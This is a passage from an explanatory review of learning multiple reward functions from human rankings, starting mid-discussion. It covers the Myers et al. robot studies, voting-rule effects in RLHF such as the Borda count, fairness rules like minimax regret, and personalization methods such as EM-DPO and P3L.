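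The 24 people in the LunarLander study ranked according to assigned instructions instead of their own preferences. Before each ranking, they saw an instruction either to land softly on the pad (with probability 0.6) or to stay in the air as long as possible (with probability 0.4). The algorithm was not given the instruction. Each person therefore supplied rankings for both modes, which the experimenters had chosen to be different. The study tests whether the algorithm can sort unlabelled human rankings, including their mistakes, into two known tasks, but not whether it can discover a disagreement that nobody planned.

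Only the Fetch study did that. Its 26 participants worked in 13 pairs. They read about the three shelves, heard that there was no correct choice and wrote down which shelves they preferred. For each query, the experimenters then randomly picked one member of the pair to answer, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

In both studies, the method learned significantly faster when it chose queries by information gain than when it chose them at random. On LunarLander, it needed 9 or 10 rankings to reach the level that random queries reached after 15, or about 35% fewer. On Fetch, it needed about 10% fewer, or one or two rankings, and by the end the two ways of choosing queries performed about equally well. Myers and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which trajectories differ in only a few ways.

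These savings concern how questions are chosen, not whether modeling people's answers requires two reward functions. The evidence on that is in an appendix, where Myers and colleagues compared the two-mode model with a simple single-reward baseline, using the randomly chosen rankings from both studies. The baseline adds up the features of every trajectory that someone ranked first and scales the total to length 1. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the test rankings. We calculated the figure for guessing as −ln 720, assuming that the paper uses natural logarithms.

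| | LunarLander | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | −6.58 | −6.58 |
| Single-reward baseline | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| Two-mode model | −5.91 | −4.70 |
| p-value, baseline against two modes | 0.0000006 | 0.11 |

On LunarLander, the single reward did worse than guessing because it made confident predictions that were often wrong. The two-mode model gave the rankings people chose about twice the probability that guessing would, taking a geometric average. That accuracy is modest, but much better than the single reward's. On Fetch, the only study that used people's own preferences, both models beat guessing comfortably, by factors of about 6.5 and 4, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

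Thirteen pairs is a small sample, and the difference was in the expected direction, so a larger study might well find an effect. Some pairs may also have agreed about the shelves, which would leave little for a second mode to explain. However, the baseline is weak. It ignores everything below first place, and its fixed length means it can't adjust how confident its predictions are. Part of the two-mode model's lead, even on LunarLander, may come from using more of each ranking. A better test would fit an ordinary one-mode Plackett-Luce model to the same complete rankings, so that the models differed only in the number of modes.

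### Limits that remain

Besides the need to choose M, Myers and colleagues name two limits. The first is that several reward functions can explain the same choices. This ambiguity is common when learning rewards from people, and in a mixture each mode may have its own. Identifiability doesn't remove it in practice, since participants in these studies supplied only 15 rankings for each method. Myers and colleagues leave the practical consequences to future work.

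The second is the effort of ranking items. People can build a ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining item, as they did in these studies, or by comparing items in pairs. Sorting six items by pairwise comparison can take ten comparisons, and sorting eight can take sixteen. The guarantee requires rankings of eight items when there are three modes. Myers and colleagues propose starting from other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, so that people would have fewer rankings to complete.

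## What separate reward functions offer to systems that serve people who disagree

Two years after the ranking paper, Bıyık and Sadigh co-authored a survey that raises the same problem for language models, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies preference-based reward learning to chatbots. The survey states that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and lists this as a fundamental limitation, meaning one that developers can't fully solve while they keep using RLHF. In three language-model projects that the survey cites, people who judged outputs agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness, but standard training treats all of it as noise and favors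 the majority where preferences really differ.

Separate reward functions let a designer see what different groups want, but they don't determine what a system should do when those groups disagree. Myers and colleagues trained one policy for each mode in simulation and gave no rule for choosing among them. The mixing coefficients are shares of the answers, not votes, and even exact population shares would not determine how much each group's wishes should count. For example, if three people like having peanuts on the middle shelf and a fourth is allergic, the majority's preference isn't enough to decide where the peanuts should go.

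### Choosing one shelf for two groups

Suppose a robot has perfectly learned the reward functions of two groups and must put every banana on the same shelf. Group A, which is 60% of the people, values the top, middle and bottom shelves at 4, 2 and 0. Group B, which is the other 40%, values them at 0, 2 and 4.

The robot could choose the shelf with the highest average reward. That is the top one, with 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, against 2 for the middle and 1.6 for the bottom. It could instead maximize the reward of the worse-off group, which means choosing the middle shelf, because each of the others leaves one group with 0. Or it could minimize the largest regret, where a group's regret is the reward it loses by not getting its favourite shelf. This also means choosing the middle shelf, which gives each group a regret of 2, while either of the others gives one group a regret of 4.

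People can reasonably disagree about which rule is fairest. A more awkward problem is that changing the reward values can change which shelf is chosen, even if each person's ranking of the shelves stays the same.

| | Highest average | Best for the worse-off group | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | Top | Middle | Middle |
| B's rewards doubled | Bottom | Middle | Middle and bottom tie |
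| B's rewards tripled | Bottom | Middle | Bottom |
| 5 added to all of A's rewards | Top | Bottom | Middle |

In the Plackett-Luce model, doubling B's rewards means that B's members answer more consistently. They may care more, or they may just have watched the clips more closely, but averaging gives them more influence either way. Adding 5 to all of A's rewards changes no ranking probability, so no amount of ranking data could show whether the robot should add it. But the addition makes A look well off whichever shelf the robot picks, so the worse-off rule gives B its favourite shelf. Adding a constant doesn't change a group's regret, because regret compares shelves only within that group, but doubling the group's rewards doubles it.

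Rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 is an obvious fix, but it treats everyone's strongest preference as equally important, and the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the original options also included putting the banana on the floor, which nobody wants and which A values at −4 and B at 0. After rescaling, A values the three shelves at 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and B values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The bottom shelf now has the highest average instead of the top shelf.

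Richer data might help a little. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that the time a person takes to answer can help show how strongly they feel. But some people read slowly, so comparing strength of feeling between people still requires an assumption that the answers can't test.

### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers who fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons also apply a rule for combining preferences, usually without having chosen it. The rule is close to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. An option's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. With unlimited data and a reward function that can give each option any value, standard training ranks options by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated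 this older result for RLHF in 2023, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate against a random alternative equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score, and the predicted rate rises with the option's reward.

In the shelf example, the top, middle and bottom shelves score about 59%, 50% and 41%. Doubling B's rewards changes these scores only to 56%, 50% and 44%, because B's members already made the same choices at least 88% of the time. The top shelf still scores highest, although the bottom shelf now has the highest average reward. Pooled comparisons reflect how many people prefer something much better than how strongly they prefer it.

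Ranking by Borda score can favour bland compromises. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda score, even though long and short ones both have a higher average reward. Borda scores also depend on which alternatives people see. The researchers estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. These variations could change the ranking on 306 questions and the winner on 136 of them.

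Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a single reward function fitted to pooled comparisons can rank X below Y even when every person prefers X. The theorem applies to rewards that are linear in fixed features, like those in the 2021 method. Such a function has to fit all the comparisons with one set of weights, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong. Averaging separate reward functions avoids this error if each is correct, because they all rank X above Y.

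### What the average reward requires

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximize the average reward. They prove that, under mild conditions, if a rule for combining people's rewards for each option must rank the options the same way for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices, the rule must be a weighted sum (plus a constant). This excludes the worse-off rule, as the example of adding 5 to A's rewards shows. The theorem doesn't cover minimizing regret, because regret also depends on the reward of each group's favourite option. Nor does it solve the problem of scale, because it takes the model of how people choose as given, so people who answer more consistently still count for more. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

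Anonymous comparisons don't reveal which option has the higher average reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y by 1 point and 40% prefer Y to X by 4 points. Across the whole group, people choose X about 45% of the time, and Y has the higher average reward. If instead 30% prefer X by 6 points and 70% prefer Y by 1.3, people still choose X about 45% of the time, but X has the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average reward from such data.

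That worst-case result applies to comparisons that aren't linked to one another. Rankings link them, so the 2021 method can recover what a designer needs to compute the average without knowing anyone's name. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some models, even two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. A designer who has that distribution can apply any of the rules above.

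Methods without separate reward functions can also serve people well on average. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) presents a method that fits which answer people prefer and ignores how strongly they prefer it, and proves that, under certain conditions, this recovers the direction of the population's average preference. On real feedback and simulated populations, the method predicted preferences better than standard training and several approaches that model user groups explicitly. Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward function and trains a policy to do as well as possible in head-to-head votes against any rival. According to Halpern and colleagues, when each person gives only one anonymous comparison, this method has essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee for average reward.

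When a designer does know the groups, learning their rewards separately can make better use of the data. Shirali and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward function. They assumed ideal data, in which every type of user answers every question. With more than three types, any training objective of the usual form that leads to the right policy must discard all the questions on which the types disagree. Fitting a reward function to each type and averaging the results avoids discarding those questions, but it requires training and storing more models.

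### Training one model to be fair to several groups

Chidambaram and colleagues chose to minimize the largest regret instead of maximizing the average. The first stage of their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type of user. It uses how well each copy predicts a person's choices to estimate how likely that person is to belong to each type. It then retrains every copy, weighting each person's answers by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. The second stage trains a single model, shifting weight towards whichever type has the largest regret.

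They tested the method on simulated users based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The 1,500 users in the training data each answered 32 questions. The largest regret of any group was 1.73 under the final model, compared with 3.18 under an ordinary model trained on the pooled answers. But the specialized copies were hardly better at predicting choices. Averaged over the four countries, the best copy for each country was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the ordinary model.

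Chidambaram and colleagues calculated the regret figures from the rewards implied by the specialized copies, the same rewards that the second stage uses. The figures are therefore good evidence that the optimization worked, but weaker evidence that people in the four countries would be more satisfied. As in the shelf example, a group that answers more consistently can have larger regrets and so shift the final model toward its preferences.

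### Fitting a system to each person

If every household has its own robot, each robot can use the shelf its household prefers. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) represent each person by a hidden variable, a short list of numbers that stands for what is distinctive about that person's preferences. One neural network estimates these numbers from a few of the person's comparisons, and another uses them to compute rewards. A new user answers some questions and gets a matching reward function and policy. Training requires several answers from each person and a record of which answers came from the same person, but no names or demographic details.

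On language tasks, this method outperformed existing ones by 10% to 25%. Poddar and colleagues also found that learned rewards could be much larger for some users than for others, which made it harder to train a policy for all of them, so they bounded the rewards. Bounding them helps with training, but it doesn't establish whose preferences are stronger.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) introduces P3L, a method meant to personalize robots without linked answers. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector, and for each comparison P3L subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. When a new user answers questions, P3L weights each direction and its opposite by how well each predicts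 the answers. The weighted sum gives the user's reward function. A second version uses linked answers to train the network, so that trajectories preferred by the same person get similar vectors.

All the users were simulated. In the hardest test, each of four users wanted a robot to do a different kitchen task, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle, and answered 180 questions.

| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Tasks completed |
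|---|---|---|
| One reward function | 55% | 0% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 52% | 10% |
| P3L, anonymous answers | 72% | 5% |
| P3L, linked answers | 78% | 66% |

The anonymous version predicted choices almost as well as the linked one, but its policies nearly always failed. A reward function can rank most pairs of recorded trajectories correctly and still train a robot poorly. Anonymous P3L did better on simpler tasks. In a test where a simulated arm reaches for one of four goals, it predicted 94% of choices by users whose goal was absent from the training data. The comparison with Variational Preference Learning is less informative, because that method scored close to chance and Kalra and colleagues had trouble training it.

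Anonymous P3L also learns less from the crowd than its description suggests. Each answer only determines which way a difference vector points, and reversing a vector doesn't change how far it extends along a direction. The crowd's answers therefore affect the PCA directions only through the average of all the difference vectors, which is close to zero if the answers of opposed groups cancel out. The directions then mostly describe how trajectories differ, regardless of which ones people prefer, and personalization depends almost entirely on the new user's own answers.

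Kalra and colleagues criticize earlier methods, including that of Myers and colleagues, for needing annotators' identities, modelling hidden contexts or producing sets of reward functions instead of directly fitting new users. Only the last criticism clearly applies to Myers and colleagues' 2021 method, which doesn't use identities, and the problem is easy to partly fix. A robot can treat the mixing coefficients as the starting probabilities that a new user belongs to each mode, then update them after each answer. In the shelf example, one choice of the bottom shelf over the top raises the probability that a user belongs to group B from 40% to 97%. Myers and colleagues didn't test this approach. It would work only for people who resemble one of the recovered modes, whereas P3L can combine directions to fit somebody new. Kalra and colleagues didn't compare the two methods experimentally.

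The evidence for personalization in general is mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that ordinary models often match or beat personalized ones, and offers a theoretical explanation for the conflicting results. Kang assumes that all users share a set of features but weight them differently. A system can learn at the best possible rate only if the users' weights vary enough to reveal every feature that could change somebody's best response. Otherwise, every method in a broad class keeps making mistakes for longer.

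### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views people hold. Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a specified perspective. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a related but separate field, since pleasing one user doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many.

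Separate reward functions could help with all three aims. A robot could show people one trajectory from each mode, follow the mode its user selects, or use the top shelf 60% of the time and the bottom shelf 40%. This split gives group A an average reward of 2.4 and group B 1.6, whereas always using the middle shelf gives both groups 2.

But Wu and Bodhwani insist that any claim of pluralism must specify whose preferences define success. The 2021 method recovers modes without information about who holds them, so a designer can't tell from its output whether a mode with a small share belongs to a small group or to a large one that the recruiters mostly missed.
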